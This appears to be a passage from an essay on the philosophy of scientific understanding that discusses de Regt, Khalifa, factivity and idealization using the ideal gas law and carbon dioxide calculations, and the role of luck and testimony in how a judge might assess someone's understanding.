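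### Newton, Kelvin and Schrödinger

De Regt argues that intelligibility varies with context, and he supports this by showing that physicists have disagreed about what makes a theory intelligible. In 1687 Newton explained the orbits of the planets by a force of gravity that acts between all bodies and weakens with the square of the distance. Many of his contemporaries thought one body could move another only by pushing it. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens found the idea of attraction absurd, and explained weight by a fine fluid that circles the Earth and presses bodies downward. Even Newton wrote in a letter that no competent thinker could believe that lifeless matter acts on distant matter with nothing in between.

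Newton answered by separating the immediate cause of a phenomenon from the causes behind it. According to Ducheyne's *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation*, Newton claimed to have shown that gravity causes the orbits, and he left open what causes gravity. He compared this to a clock, where a person can understand how the wheels drive one another without knowing why the weight that drives them is heavy.

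Later physicists grew up with Newton's theory and learned to think with it. They stopped worrying about action at a distance, even though the law of gravity had not changed since 1687. In 1847 Hermann von Helmholtz wrote that nature would be completely comprehensible only when physicists had traced everything to attractions and repulsions between particles, with strengths that depend only on distance. His standard of intelligibility was the kind of attraction that Huygens had found unintelligible.

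Many nineteenth-century physicists wanted mechanical models. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, told an audience in Baltimore in 1884 that he could understand a thing only if he could make a mechanical model of it, and that this was why he could not accept James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light is an electromagnetic wave. Yet Maxwell had used a mechanical model to develop that theory, imagining space full of spinning cells with small wheels between them. He worked out how such a machine would behave and later restated the theory without it. Ludwig Boltzmann, who, like Maxwell, helped develop the kinetic theory of gases, also took a more relaxed view than Kelvin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics*, he stressed from the 1880s onwards that the atomic view of matter was at best an analogy or picture of reality.

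Mechanical models worked well for gases, up to a point. It takes more heat to warm a gas that is free to expand than one in a sealed container. The ratio between the two amounts is (*f* + 2)/*f*, where *f* is the number of independent ways a molecule can hold energy. If a molecule were a solid lump, it could move in three directions and spin about three axes, so *f* would be 6 and the ratio would be 1.33, but the measured value for air is about 1.40. In 1876 Boltzmann proposed that the molecules of such gases are like dumbbells, with two atoms joined by a rigid bar. Spinning a dumbbell about its own bar doesn't change its energy, so *f* is 5 and the ratio is exactly 1.40.

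De Regt counts the dumbbell as another model that improved the understanding of gases. Maxwell was not satisfied with it, because the light that gases give off showed that their molecules also vibrate, and the vibrations should have added to *f* and made the result wrong. Until quantum theory arrived, physicists could not explain why the vibrations did not add to *f*. No mechanical model of Kelvin's kind can reproduce that theory.

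The founders of quantum theory then disagreed about whether understanding atoms requires visualizing them. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up the idea that electrons follow orbits and instead used tables of numbers, called matrices, that corresponded to the light an atom could emit. Erwin Schrödinger disliked the difficult algebra and the lack of anything to visualize. He believed that people cannot understand what they cannot represent in space and time, and in 1926 he published a rival theory that described the electron as a wave. Heisenberg privately told a colleague that what Schrödinger wrote about visualizability was rubbish. Schrödinger also argued that the two theories were mathematically equivalent, so physicists could not choose between them by their predictions.

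Most physicists preferred to work with waves, because they already knew how to handle wave equations. For example, the wave of an electron in a narrow box has to fit between the walls, as the wave on a guitar string fits between the string's two ends. If we make the box narrower, the wave must become shorter, and in quantum theory a shorter wave means a higher momentum. So we can see at once that squeezing an electron raises its energy, which is much harder to see from a table of numbers. Halving the width of the box makes the lowest energy four times as high.

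In 1927 Heisenberg wrote that we intuitively understand a physical theory when we can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have seen that it never leads to contradictions. This definition is very close to de Regt's test combined with his demand for consistency, and it doesn't mention pictures. By this standard, Schrödinger was right that a picture makes a theory easier to use but wrong to think that nobody could understand a theory without one. A judge who thinks in diagrams should remember this before failing someone who doesn't.

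### Using a theory without believing it

Ducheyne argues that the 2005 criterion is too strong. It holds that scientists understand only when their skills match the qualities that make a theory intelligible to them. Newton's theory, for example, lacked the quality that mattered most to Huygens, a mechanism in which bodies push one another, so by this criterion he should not have been able to understand it. But Huygens could follow it both qualitatively and mathematically. Ducheyne concludes that scientists can understand one another's theories even when they disagree about what counts as a proper explanation.

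Newton's first proposition in the *Principia* helps show how this was possible. Suppose the Sun is at *S* and a planet moves from *A* to *B* in a short time. If no force acted on it, it would travel the same distance in the same direction in the next equal interval and reach *c*. But at *B* a force towards the Sun deflects it, and it arrives at *C*, where the line from *c* to *C* is parallel to *SB*. Triangles *SAB* and *SBc* have the same area because their bases *AB* and *Bc* are equal and lie on one line. Triangles *SBc* and *SBC* also have the same area because they share the base *SB* and their tips lie on a line parallel to it. So the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the planet must move faster when it is closer to the Sun. The proof holds for any force directed at the Sun, whether the Sun attracts the planet or a fluid pushes it inward, so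 Huygens could accept every step.

De Regt told Ducheyne in 2007 that the criterion covers only the first step in understanding a theory. This doesn't answer the objection, because Huygens seems to have taken the first step and several more. The 2017 book contains a better reply, which *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti 2023) describes. De Regt distinguishes scientific intelligibility, which people achieve by using a theory to explain and predict, from metaphysical intelligibility, which depends on a view of the world that makes sense to them. Newton's theory was scientifically but not metaphysically intelligible to Huygens.

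Hubert and Malfatti think de Regt still gives metaphysics too much weight, because he treats both the ability to use a theory and the theory's fit with people's beliefs about what the world is like as kinds of intelligibility. They point out that a person can become an expert in astrology for the money while thinking it is fantasy. They would therefore count only the ability to use the theory as intelligibility, and keep people's beliefs about what the world is like separate.

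For a judge, this is the better policy, since an agent's approval of a theory is no sign that it can use the theory. But de Regt keeps the connection because a person's view of the world often supplies the tools he thinks with. Huygens accepted that the planets are drawn towards the Sun but not that every particle of matter attracts every other. He calculated that the Earth's rotation flattens it at the poles by about 1 part in 578. Newton, who assumed that every particle attracts, got about 1 part in 230, which is closer to the modern figure of 1 in 298. Huygens could follow Newton's theory despite his own view of matter, but that view affected what he used the theory for.

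### Gaining understanding and having it

Lawler objects that de Regt doesn't separate how scientists acquire understanding from what that understanding consists in. Maxwell may have come to understand gases by building models of them, but a student can now understand them without having built any. If the criteria describe only how scientists arrive at understanding, a judge can't use them to decide whether someone already has it.

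Lawler adds that the main criterion leaves out the person who understands. It requires only that an explanation of the right kind exist, and that explanation could sit unread in an archive. De Regt doesn't say whether a scientific community understands a phenomenon when a single pioneer knows the explanation, or whether more of its members would have to know it. He also holds that understanding comes in degrees, but an explanation either meets the criterion or doesn't.

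De Regt's description of his aims partly confirms Lawler's reading. In 2019 he called the theory first and foremost a descriptive account of how scientists acquire understanding. But in the same article he also says what understanding is, accepting that on his view it is the cognitive skill people need to construct explanations. *Scientific understanding: truth or dare?* (de Regt 2015) similarly identifies it with an ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. According to *EMU and inference* (Newman 2013), de Regt gave a version for individuals in 2009, on which a person understands something if she knows how to use an intelligible theory to explain it. A judge should use this version, because it answers the objection about the unread explanation. It gives no way to compare two people who both satisfy it, but she can use Khalifa's principles for that.

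Lawler also points out that if scientists recognise a theory's consequences because they can use it, then recognising them is a sign that the theory is intelligible to them, not a condition for its being intelligible. She says the test can't settle whether a theory is intelligible, because it gives only a sufficient condition. This is correct, but a judge can still accept a pass. Someone who fails may still find the theory intelligible, just as someone who stays on the edge of a pool may be able to swim, so the judge should try something else after a failure.

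Passing de Regt's test may not show enough understanding. Lawler notes that the test commits de Regt to saying that a mere correlation can provide understanding. A sailor who knows only that storms follow a falling barometer would pass, so the judge should also ask one of Woodward's questions, such as what would happen if somebody held the barometer's needle up.

### Whether the skill is only more knowledge

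Khalifa's *Inaugurating Understanding or Repackaging Explanation?* (2012) argues that older ideas about explanation can replace de Regt's account without loss. De Regt's example is a student who has memorised Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, but can't use it to explain why jets fly. For contrast, Khalifa proposes that understanding amounts to knowing three things: that the explanation's premises are true, that the thing to be explained is true, and what connects them. The student doesn't know the connection. Khalifa says that if the only other thing he needs is some skill in deduction, we can recognise that without a theory of understanding.

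Newman defends the need for a skill with the example of his four-year-old daughter. She can memorise the explanation that air moves faster over the curved top of a wing than under the flat bottom, so the greater pressure underneath holds the plane up. She knows what the words mean and believes what her father tells her, so Newman says she knows the explanation. But when he asks how a hang-glider stays up, she only stares at him. His philosophy students hear the same explanation and see that it applies to hang-gliders, although they couldn't say what would happen if the wing were twice as large. Newman concludes that the students have a kind of know-how his daughter lacks.

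Khalifa replies in *EMU Defended* that the difference can be described in two ways. The students may know more, since they also know why hang-gliders fly and, in more detail, how the pressure difference produces lift. Or they may have an ability that the girl lacks. Khalifa has never denied that understanding involves abilities. He claims only that they are the same reliable abilities a person needs to know a correct explanation.

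De Regt thinks that understanding takes more than knowing an explanation. In their review of Khalifa's 2017 book, de Regt and Höhl describe a student who believes, and perhaps even knows, her professor's explanation of an electric circuit, but has no idea what would happen if a resistor replaced one of the small lamps. They conclude that answering what-if questions takes an ability separate from knowing the explanation.

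If Khalifa counts the ability as part of knowing an explanation, the disagreement is mostly about what to call it, and a judge has to test for it either way. In practice, it would be a mistake to rely on his other suggestion, that the students just know more explanations. Newman's daughter could memorise a second paragraph about hang-gliders and a third about helicopters and still be unable to answer a question about kites. A skill extends to cases that nobody has listed. A student can also use it to find what is wrong with the explanation. She might ask how some planes fly upside down, with the curved side of the wing facing the ground. They can do so because the tilt of the wing matters as well as its shape, and the memorised paragraph leaves out the tilt.

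Khalifa has since moved closer to de Regt. His *Should friends and frenemies of understanding be friends?* (2022) argues for combining the two accounts. He says that de Regt's account improves his own on how scientists come to consider possible explanations, and that his own account is better on how they compare those explanations. This division seems sensible, because someone who can use a theory will think of more explanations but still has to check them against their rivals.

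### Whether a contextual standard can fail anyone

On de Regt's account, a theory is intelligible to whoever can use it, but a group can't establish that it understands something just by its own standards. De Regt distinguishes *prescriptive* norms, which scientists should follow to achieve understanding, from *evaluative* norms, which are used to assess whether a particular result provides it. He gives scientists hardly any rules about which theories to use, except that they should use intelligible ones. But others can still evaluate a group's claim to understanding by checking whether the group can use its theory and whether its explanations are adequate and consistent.

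His example is the chemical revolution of the late eighteenth century. According to phlogiston theory, burning things and heated metals give off phlogiston and need air to absorb it. This explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar, since the air can absorb only so much. It also explained why metals are all shiny and easy to shape, which Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory did not. Joseph Priestley was working with phlogiston theory when he isolated oxygen in 1774, and he called it "dephlogisticated air".

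A metal that has lost something should weigh less, but the powder it turns into in the fire, which chemists called a *calx*, weighs more. This looks fatal to the theory now, but many chemists at the time were more interested in the properties of substances than in quantities, and they thought of weight as one more property that could change. Lavoisier made weight central. He found that burning phosphorus absorbs air, and he inferred that burning things and heated metals take up one component of the air, which he named oxygen.

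The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang has compared what the two theories achieved. Both sides wanted to explain burning and acids, but only the phlogiston chemists cared much about explaining the properties of compounds from those of their ingredients, and only Lavoisier's side worked on a theory of heat. The phlogiston chemists valued completeness, while Lavoisier's side valued simplicity. Chang finds no clear reason to have preferred either theory at the end of the century. De Regt agrees, and he concludes that both Priestley and Lavoisier had some understanding of burning, even though phlogiston does not exist. He doesn't extend this tolerance to the present, because modern chemistry explains everything that either theory did and hardly anyone can now think in terms of phlogiston.

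Both sides meet de Regt's standard in this example, but individuals can fail it, such as the student who can't use Bernoulli's principle. In his book, de Regt also uses the standard to reject intelligent design, the view that a designer is responsible for features of living things, because nobody can construct specific and accurate explanations from its principles. In a review, Khalifa questions whether this is consistent, since de Regt accepts psychology and sociology while admitting that their principles are loose. Khalifa also worries that de Regt's conditions would let in just-so stories, which are explanations made up after the event to fit a single fact. The test gives de Regt a partial defence, because someone who has only such a story can't say what else should follow from it.

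The standard is weakest when a whole community agrees to overlook a failure. De Regt treats even empirical adequacy as a value that different groups may rank differently, and he says that phlogiston theory was adequate enough from the point of view of the chemists who used it. A historian may well want to judge them from that point of view, but someone deciding whether to rely on them can take the standard of accuracy from the job she needs done. Suppose she needs to know how much lead a refiner will get from 100 grams of lead oxide, a calx of lead. The answer is about 93 grams, because the oxygen leaves. In phlogiston theory, a metal is its calx with phlogiston added, so a chemist who relies on it has no reason to expect less than 100 grams. His explanation is not adequate for this job, even if none of his colleagues care about weight.

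## Deciding whether the theory or model must be true

De Regt holds that the phlogiston chemists had some understanding of burning. This view conflicts with *factivity*, the requirement that what a person understands, or the theory or model she uses to understand it, be true.

De Regt thinks this requirement leads to a dilemma. Scientists often seem to gain understanding from theories and models that are highly unrealistic or even fictional, so either understanding does not require truth, or scientists lack understanding in many practical cases and perhaps in all of them. He gives up the requirement. Wilkenfeld (2015) goes through De Regt's examples in *MUDdy understanding*. Economists assume that people always choose rationally whatever benefits them most, which is plainly false. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an *idealization*. Biologists study evolution in fruit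 flies, although the features that make flies convenient also make them a poor guide to other species. Newton explained the tides by a force of gravity. General relativity has no such force, so his explanation was also false, though not deliberately.

A judge has to decide how much truth to require of a model. If she requires every part to be true, she will fail nearly every engineer, and Tom as well, since he treats gas molecules as points. But she will find it hard to fail a fluent astrologer if she requires no truth at all.

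### How much has to be true

Hardly anyone disputes that the fact to be explained must be true. Nobody understands why a can burst if it didn't burst. Most philosophers also think the person must have the cause right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who doesn't understand why his house burned down, because he believes an arsonist did it when the real cause was faulty wiring.

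The dispute is about the rest of the theory or model. Strict factivity requires all of it to be true, so an expert with one false belief about a minor detail would not understand her own field. Doyle, Egan and colleagues write in *Non-Factive Understanding* that they know of no philosopher of understanding who takes this position about the ideal gas law. Jonathan Kvanvig requires only the central claims to be true. According to Hannon, Kvanvig accepts that people can understand a subject while holding some false beliefs about peripheral matters, though they would always be better off without them.

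Elgin argues that someone can understand a subject even if a central belief they hold about it is false. A seven-year-old who has learned that humans descended from apes is wrong, strictly speaking, because humans and the great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. The mistake is central to her view of human evolution, but she understands more than a child who thinks people and apes are unrelated. Copernicus likewise thought the Earth goes around the Sun in a circle, when its path is closer to an ellipse.

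These examples count against Kvanvig's requirement but not against a slightly looser one. The child and Copernicus both have beliefs near the truth, and both would understand more if corrected. Khalifa's account allows for this, since he requires only an approximately true explanation for minimal understanding.

Cases are harder when scientists keep using a claim they know is false. Elgin calls such claims "felicitous falsehoods". Linda Zagzebski's example is the rule that a body falling in a vacuum speeds up by 32 feet per second every second, which ignores the pull of everything except the Earth. She thinks people understand falling bodies better with this rule than with the far more complicated truth. Hannon replies that this shows only how limited people are, and that a mind without our limits might do better with nothing but truths. He may be right about such a mind, but every person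 or AI system we judge is limited, so we need a standard that allows for simplification.

Pritchard's reply is more useful to the judge. He points out that a scientist can *accept* the gas law, reasoning from it for some purpose, without *believing* that any gas fits it exactly. Such a scientist has no false belief for the judge to count against her. If she instead took the ideal gas for a description of real gases, her understanding would be flawed, even if she got the same answers in every exercise. The judge can tell the two cases apart by asking the scientist what the model leaves out.

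### Effectiveness in place of truth

If understanding doesn't require truth, some other condition has to rule out an astrologer's claim to understanding. In *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, De Regt and Gijsbers (2017) propose replacing the usual requirement that a theory or model represent the world truthfully with a requirement that it be effective. Gurova (2021), in *The Uses of Truth*, quotes their definition of effectiveness as "the tendency to produce useful scientific outcomes", such as correct predictions, successful practical applications and fruitful ideas for further research.

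De Regt and Gijsbers mainly use examples of theories that scientists have since replaced. Phlogiston theory inspired Priestley's work on oxygen and the experiments in which Henry Cavendish isolated hydrogen in 1766. Other physicists thought heat was a fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. There is no such fluid, but in 1824 Sadi Carnot used the idea to work out that the largest share of heat an engine can turn into work depends only on the temperatures it runs between, and engineers still rely on his result. Astrology and the theory that angels push the planets have produced nothing comparable, so they hold that neither gives understanding.

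Khalifa also uses the word "effectiveness", but on the other side of the debate. In his 2017 book he expands the idea of knowledge to cover idealizations, on the principle that "effectiveness is to acceptance as truth is to belief". Scientists may accept an idealization if it helps them predict new phenomena, answer why-questions and control things. Gurova argues that this list is much the same as de Regt and Gijsbers's, because every item on both depends on drawing inferences.

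She also notices that someone who gives up truth in the theory still needs it in the measurements and predictions. A defender of effectiveness can treat a theory as what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called an "inference ticket", a rule for inferring some statements from others that is itself neither true nor false. But Tom can't work out the pressure in a hot can unless he starts from the true temperature and starting pressure, and his answer is useful only if it is true, or nearly so.

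Effectiveness has a further weakness as a standard for a judge, because people establish it from what a theory has already done. In 1900, Newton's theory of gravity had more than two centuries of success behind it, but an engineer who relied on it alone to design a satellite navigation system would have failed. As general relativity predicts, clocks on the satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and light travels more than 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds. De Regt and Gijsbers cite the correction for this effect as a successful application of general relativity. Newton's theory remains effective for bridges and tides, so a judge also has to ask what a theory is effective for.

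### What a false assumption can convey

The strongest reply to Elgin and de Regt is that a good idealization conveys something true. Strevens holds that when physicists falsely set the forces between gas molecules to zero, they convey the true claim that these forces make no difference to the behaviour they want to explain. Bokulich, in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, argues that fictional models explain when they correctly capture what depends on what, and applies this to Newton's account of the tides. Newton's theory implies, for example, that if the Moon were half as far away, its effect on the tides would be about eight times as strong, and general relativity gives practically the same answer.

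Doyle and colleagues accept that idealizations convey such truths but deny that this settles the matter. They derive the ideal gas law in a way that shows where the false assumption comes in. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas from its *partition function*, *Z*, which roughly counts the states the gas can be in and gives more weight to the likelier ones. If the molecules ignore one another, each has a number of possible positions proportional to the volume *V*, wherever the others are. For *N* molecules we multiply these numbers together, so *Z* is proportional to *V*ᴺ. The pressure is

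*P* = *kT* × d(ln *Z*)/d*V*,

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The part of ln *Z* that depends on volume is *N* ln *V*, and its derivative is *N*/*V*. So *P* = *NkT*/*V*, which is the ideal gas law.

Without the assumption, the derivation cannot reach *V*ᴺ, because the possible positions of each molecule depend on where all the others are. John Greco would say that the assumption is true enough, just as we can know that it is three o'clock when it is a minute past. Doyle and colleagues answer that the comparison fails, because the molecules in a real gas interact all the time. They have to, or the gas would never settle to a definite temperature and pressure. This is a good objection to Greco but not to Strevens, who can grant that the molecules interact constantly and still say that these interactions make almost no difference to the pressure when the gas is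 thin.

Doyle and colleagues think that to show understanding doesn't require truth, one must find a falsehood that gives understanding at least as good as we would get by dropping it or replacing it with something more accurate. Giving some understanding is not enough, since Copernicus's circles did that. Moti Mizrahi thinks the ideal gas law fails this test, because van der Waals's equation is more accurate and holds over a wider range. Doyle and colleagues reply that the equation is a different law, so a better explanation of it needn't be a better explanation of the ideal gas law.

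A more serious rival is the *virial expansion*,

*PV*/(*NkT*) = 1 + *B*/*V* + *C*/*V*² + …,

in which *B* allows for interactions between pairs of molecules, *C* for interactions among three at a time, and so on. As the container gets larger, every term after the 1 shrinks towards zero, leaving the ideal gas law. This derivation doesn't assume that molecules ignore one another and also explains why physicists can get away with assuming it. Doyle and colleagues, who include Khalifa, still call the contest roughly a draw. In their view, the first derivation shows more clearly *that* interactions are irrelevant and the second shows *why*. The second takes more calculation, and it needs an idealization of its own, an infinitely large gas.

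The false assumption that particles don't interact has also been useful in studying liquid helium. When physicists treat the liquid as a gas of such particles, they predict that it will change into a new state at 3.3 kelvin. Helium does become a superfluid, which flows without friction, at 2.17 kelvin. The predicted temperature is about 50% too high, but the model correctly predicts the change of state.

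The two derivations seem equally good for explaining the gas law to a class. But someone who is going to rely on the law needs to know how quickly it becomes inaccurate as the container shrinks, and only the second derivation contains that information.

### Carbon dioxide in a large and a small container

We can see this by putting one mole of carbon dioxide, which is 44 grams, in containers of different sizes at 300 kelvin, or 27 °C. The ideal gas law for one mole is *P* = *RT*/*V*, where *R* is the gas constant, 0.0821 litre-atmospheres per mole per kelvin. Van der Waals's equation is

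*P* = *RT*/(*V* − *b*) − *a*/*V*².

The constant *b* reduces the volume to allow for the space the molecules take up, and *a* measures how strongly they attract one another. For carbon dioxide, *b* is about 0.0427 litres per mole and *a* is about 3.59 litre²-atmospheres per mole².

| Volume (litres) | Ideal gas law (atm) | Van der Waals (atm) | Ideal figure too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 | 1.001 | 0.997 | 0.4% |
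| 2 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 49.2 | 39.5 | 25% |

The last column uses van der Waals's figures as the correct values, though they too are approximations. In the half-litre container, the space the molecules take up would by itself raise the pressure from 49.2 to 53.8 atmospheres, but their attraction to each other lowers it by 14.4.

We can also estimate the error without working out either pressure. For one mole, van der Waals's equation gives the virial coefficient *B* as *b* − *a*/(*RT*), which here is about −0.10 litres. The true pressure is then lower than the ideal figure by roughly 10 per cent divided by the volume in litres, which is 5 per cent at 2 litres and 20 per cent at half a litre. This agrees with the table, because when the ideal figure is 25 per cent too high, the true pressure is 20 per cent below it.

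A false model can serve an agent well if she knows where it fails. Suppose two technicians check whether a half-litre cylinder still holds its 44 grams of gas, and the gauge reads 39.5 atmospheres. Both use the ideal gas law. The first believes the law is true, calculates that the cylinder holds 35 grams, and reports a leak. The second knows that the law ignores attraction between molecules and that the gas is dense enough for this to matter, so she looks up a better equation and finds that no gas is missing. In a 24.6-litre cylinder, they would have given the same answer, so a judge who tested them only at that volume could not have known which of them understood the law's limits.

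The same gas also shows a limit to Strevens's reply. At 1,000 kelvin in the half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 164 atmospheres and van der Waals's equation gives 165. According to van der Waals's equation, the size and attraction of the molecules each change the pressure by about 9 per cent, but the two effects happen to cancel. With nitrogen in the same container, the two equations would differ by about 5 per cent. So an idealized model can give the right answer even when what it leaves out matters. The judge should ask what would happen with a different gas.

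### Accuracy and ability as separate measures

The second technician has a truer picture of the gas, and she can do more with it. These two advantages are easy to confuse. Wilkenfeld argues that understanding has at least two separate measures. One is *representational accuracy*, or how closely a person's picture resembles the thing. The other is *intelligibility*, which he defines more broadly than de Regt does, as whatever a person can do or correctly infer because she understands. Either measure may matter more, depending on the context. A bridge builder mainly needs ability, and the writer of a theoretical physics textbook mainly needs accuracy, though each would understand better with more of the other. Hubert and Malfatti build on this proposal and include both measures among their conditions for ideal understanding.

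Wilkenfeld uses the history of astronomy to argue that accuracy matters to understanding. When Copernicus first put the Sun at the centre, his predictions were less accurate than those of astronomers who followed Ptolemy and put the Earth there. If understanding depends only on what people can do with a theory, Ptolemy's followers understood the backward motion of Mars better than Copernicus's did. De Regt and Gijsbers accept this conclusion. Wilkenfeld finds it hard to believe, because the Copernicans were right about what moves around what.

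Wilkenfeld adds an imaginary case in which people predict the future from the livers of dead animals and, by chance, are always right about where Venus will appear. De Regt and Gijsbers reply that anyone who acted on such advice would soon run into trouble, because nothing connects the livers to the planet. Wilkenfeld answers that we can imagine their actions being just as lucky. This adds little to the argument, since few people have firm opinions about a world so strange, and he admits this.

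For ability, he relies on a 2014 paper he wrote with Hellmann. In the paper's example, each simulated termite wanders at random until it meets a wood chip. If it is already carrying a chip, it drops that chip there, and if not, it picks up the one it found. Eventually the chips form heaps. Wilkenfeld and Hellmann claim that no statement lets a person see how this happens, and that only someone who runs the simulation really grasps it.

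This example is weaker than they suggest, because there is such a statement. Termites drop chips only where they find others, so new heaps hardly ever start, while a heap that loses its last chip is gone for good. Their other example, chess, is better. Someone might know every principle in the books and still play badly, and most people would hesitate to say that she understands the game as well as a strong player does. Kelp takes the opposite view of a more extreme case, holding that a being that knew everything but couldn't draw any inferences would still understand everything. Whether or not he is right, nobody would hire such a being to run a recycling yard, because the job requires drawing inferences.

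The two measures are less separate than Wilkenfeld implies. He says that easily getting incorrect predictions from a theory can't be a mark of good understanding, so his measure of ability already includes accuracy about whatever people can check. It leaves out accuracy about the things that produce those results, such as molecules or the arrangement of the planets, which can matter when somebody asks a new kind of question. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so we could never see it more than about half lit. In Copernicus's, it also passes behind the Sun and should then look almost full. Astronomers could not check this with the naked eye, and for decades it made no difference to their astronomical tables. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus was nearly full.

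## Checking where the understanding came from: luck and testimony

A person can have a true account of something, and be able to use it, only because she got lucky or somebody told her. Edmund Gettier showed in a 1963 paper that the origin of a belief matters to whether it counts as knowledge. In a typical *Gettier case*, a walker mistakes a shaggy dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, lying out of sight behind the dog. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but most philosophers say he doesn't have knowledge, because he is right by accident.

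If luck undermines understanding in the same way, a judge has to find out where an agent's beliefs came from. If it doesn't, she can concentrate on whether the beliefs are true and what the agent can do with them.

### The Comanche book and the house fire

Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding can survive this kind of luck. He imagined someone reading an accurate history book that explains why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. Most other books on the subject are full of errors, and she could easily have picked up one of those. Kvanvig says her luck in choosing the book prevents her from knowing why the Comanche dominated. But he thinks she still understands why, because once her beliefs are true, understanding depends only on whether she sees how they explain one another.

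Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, replies that the example could describe either a reliable book surrounded by bad ones or an unreliable book that is right by chance. To illustrate the unreliable book, he invents an author who claims that the Comanche lived by barter, that barter made them competitive and cunning, and that these traits won them their battles. The author has studied only one such economy and hasn't considered other causes. Grimm says that even if the author turns out to be right, he doesn't understand why the Comanche dominated the plains, and it is hard to see how his reader could.

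Grimm's conclusion is better than this argument for it. A creationist teacher who has mastered the theory of evolution could teach it well, and her pupils might then understand why species change even if she doesn't understand it herself. They can because what she tells them is reliable, whatever she believes. The author in Grimm's example isn't reliable, and that seems to be the real problem with the book. Grimm also considers a book with no explanations, only claims that a negligent writer made up and that all happen to be true. A reader who builds an explanation from them has achieved something, but Grimm denies that she understands the actual Comanche.

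Duncan Pritchard agrees with Grimm about made-up facts and with Kvanvig about the good book among bad ones. His main example is a house fire, which *Reassessing lucky understanding* (2022) retells. Nero comes home to find his house in flames and asks a firefighter what caused it. She correctly tells him it was a faulty breaker box. Unknown to Nero, most of the other apparent firefighters there are people in costume who would have misled him. Pritchard calls this *environmental luck*, because nothing went wrong in how Nero formed his belief, but he could easily have asked an impostor instead. Pritchard thinks Nero understands why his house burned down, even though he doesn't know why.

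Suppose instead that Nero asks someone in costume, who makes up an answer that happens to be true. This time the luck comes between the fact and the belief, as it did with the sheep. Pritchard says that Nero neither knows nor understands why the house burned down.

| The source | Kvanvig | Pritchard | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, among other reliable sources | Knows and understands | Knows and understands | Knows and understands |
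| Reliable, among mostly unreliable sources | Understands only | Understands only | Both or neither, depending on the details |
| Unreliable, but right by chance | Understands only | Neither | Neither |

### Whether luck undoes understanding

Grimm thinks knowledge and understanding always go together, even in bad surroundings. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne, who gives six children a book each and asks them to look up the capital of Austria. Only one of the books has the right answer, Vienna. Hawthorne finds that people readily say the child with that book knows the capital, although she got it by luck. Grimm adds that we would hesitate if the authors had used a Ouija board, or if the child had already believed twenty other books full of falsehoods. He thinks our judgments about understanding shift in the same way, so if Kvanvig's reader understands, we have no reason to deny that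 she also knows.

He also describes a case of bad surroundings in which understanding seems to be missing. Becky watches a blacksmith shatter a chestnut with his hammer, and correctly concludes that the blow shattered it. But the blacksmith usually heats the anvil so that the heat bursts the chestnut, and times his swing so that the hammer only grazes it at that moment. Today he forgot to heat the anvil. On ninety-nine days out of a hundred, Becky would have been wrong about the cause, and Grimm concludes that she doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered today.

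Becky's luck differs from Nero's in a way a judge can detect. If we ask Becky what would have happened if the hammer had missed, she will say that the chestnut would have stayed whole. That is true today but false on nearly every other day, and she doesn't know how narrow her account's scope is because she has no idea that it depends on the anvil's temperature. Nero's account of his fire would be no better if everyone at the scene had been a real firefighter. His luck affects only how easily he could have been misled, which matters if he is going to keep asking bystanders for information. This may be why Pritchard's verdict on Nero and Grimm's verdict on Becky both seem plausible.

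Grimm takes understanding to be knowledge of causes, and so vulnerable to the same kinds of luck as other knowledge. Alison Hills holds that understanding isn't knowledge and can survive circumstances that destroy knowledge. In her example, a student reads that Napoleon was well organised, tactically astute and ruthless, and concludes that he was a great military leader. The student can explain why, and can do the same for Wellington and Marlborough. Then a history teacher he trusts tells him that Napoleon was not a great leader. The student doesn't know that the teacher irrationally dislikes Napoleon, but ignores him anyway. Hills says that the student no longer knows why Napoleon was a great leader, because he has dismissed what looks like good evidence that Napoleon wasn't one, but that he still understands why.

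Hannon doesn't share this intuition. He thinks it is just as natural to say that the student only believes he understands, and notes that Hills herself admits that "You understand why p but you do not know why p" sounds wrong. He has similar doubts about an example of Dellsén's. Alice has failed every school assignment this year, then sees geometry for the first time and proves Pythagoras's theorem without help. This attempt feels the same to her as the failed ones, so she has no good reason to trust it. Dellsén says she clearly understands the theorem. Hannon suggests that if she believes in her proof irrationally, she may only have been lucky.

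Dellsén seems right about Alice. A mathematician can check every line of her proof without asking where it came from, and if the lines are correct and Alice can explain how each follows from the last, her poor record no longer matters. But nobody can tell just by reading the Comanche book whether its facts are true. So a judge who can check an account herself has less reason to worry about its origin than one who can't.

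Understanding could still be a kind of knowledge even if Hills is right that luck can't undo it. Grimm's *Understanding* gives the example of Paul, who knows how to fix a computer. If we later find out that he learned this by luck, we don't conclude that he can't fix it. We judge know-how by whether the person has the ability, and understanding may be a kind of know-how.

### Hills's six abilities

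If understanding consists in abilities, learning from an expert becomes a problem. People learn from experts all the time *that* something is so. But Linda Zagzebski says that nobody can give another person understanding, except in the indirect sense that a good teacher can recreate the conditions that produce it. Hills agrees that testimony is not usually a good way to acquire understanding. On her account, if *q* is the reason why *p*, a person who understands why *p* can do six things in the right circumstances:

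1. follow an explanation of why *p* that someone else gives;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is probable;
4. conclude from a similar fact, *q*′, that a similar result, *p*′, is true or probable;
5. give the right explanation, *q*, when she is told that *p*;
6. give the right explanation, *q*′, when she is told that *p*′.

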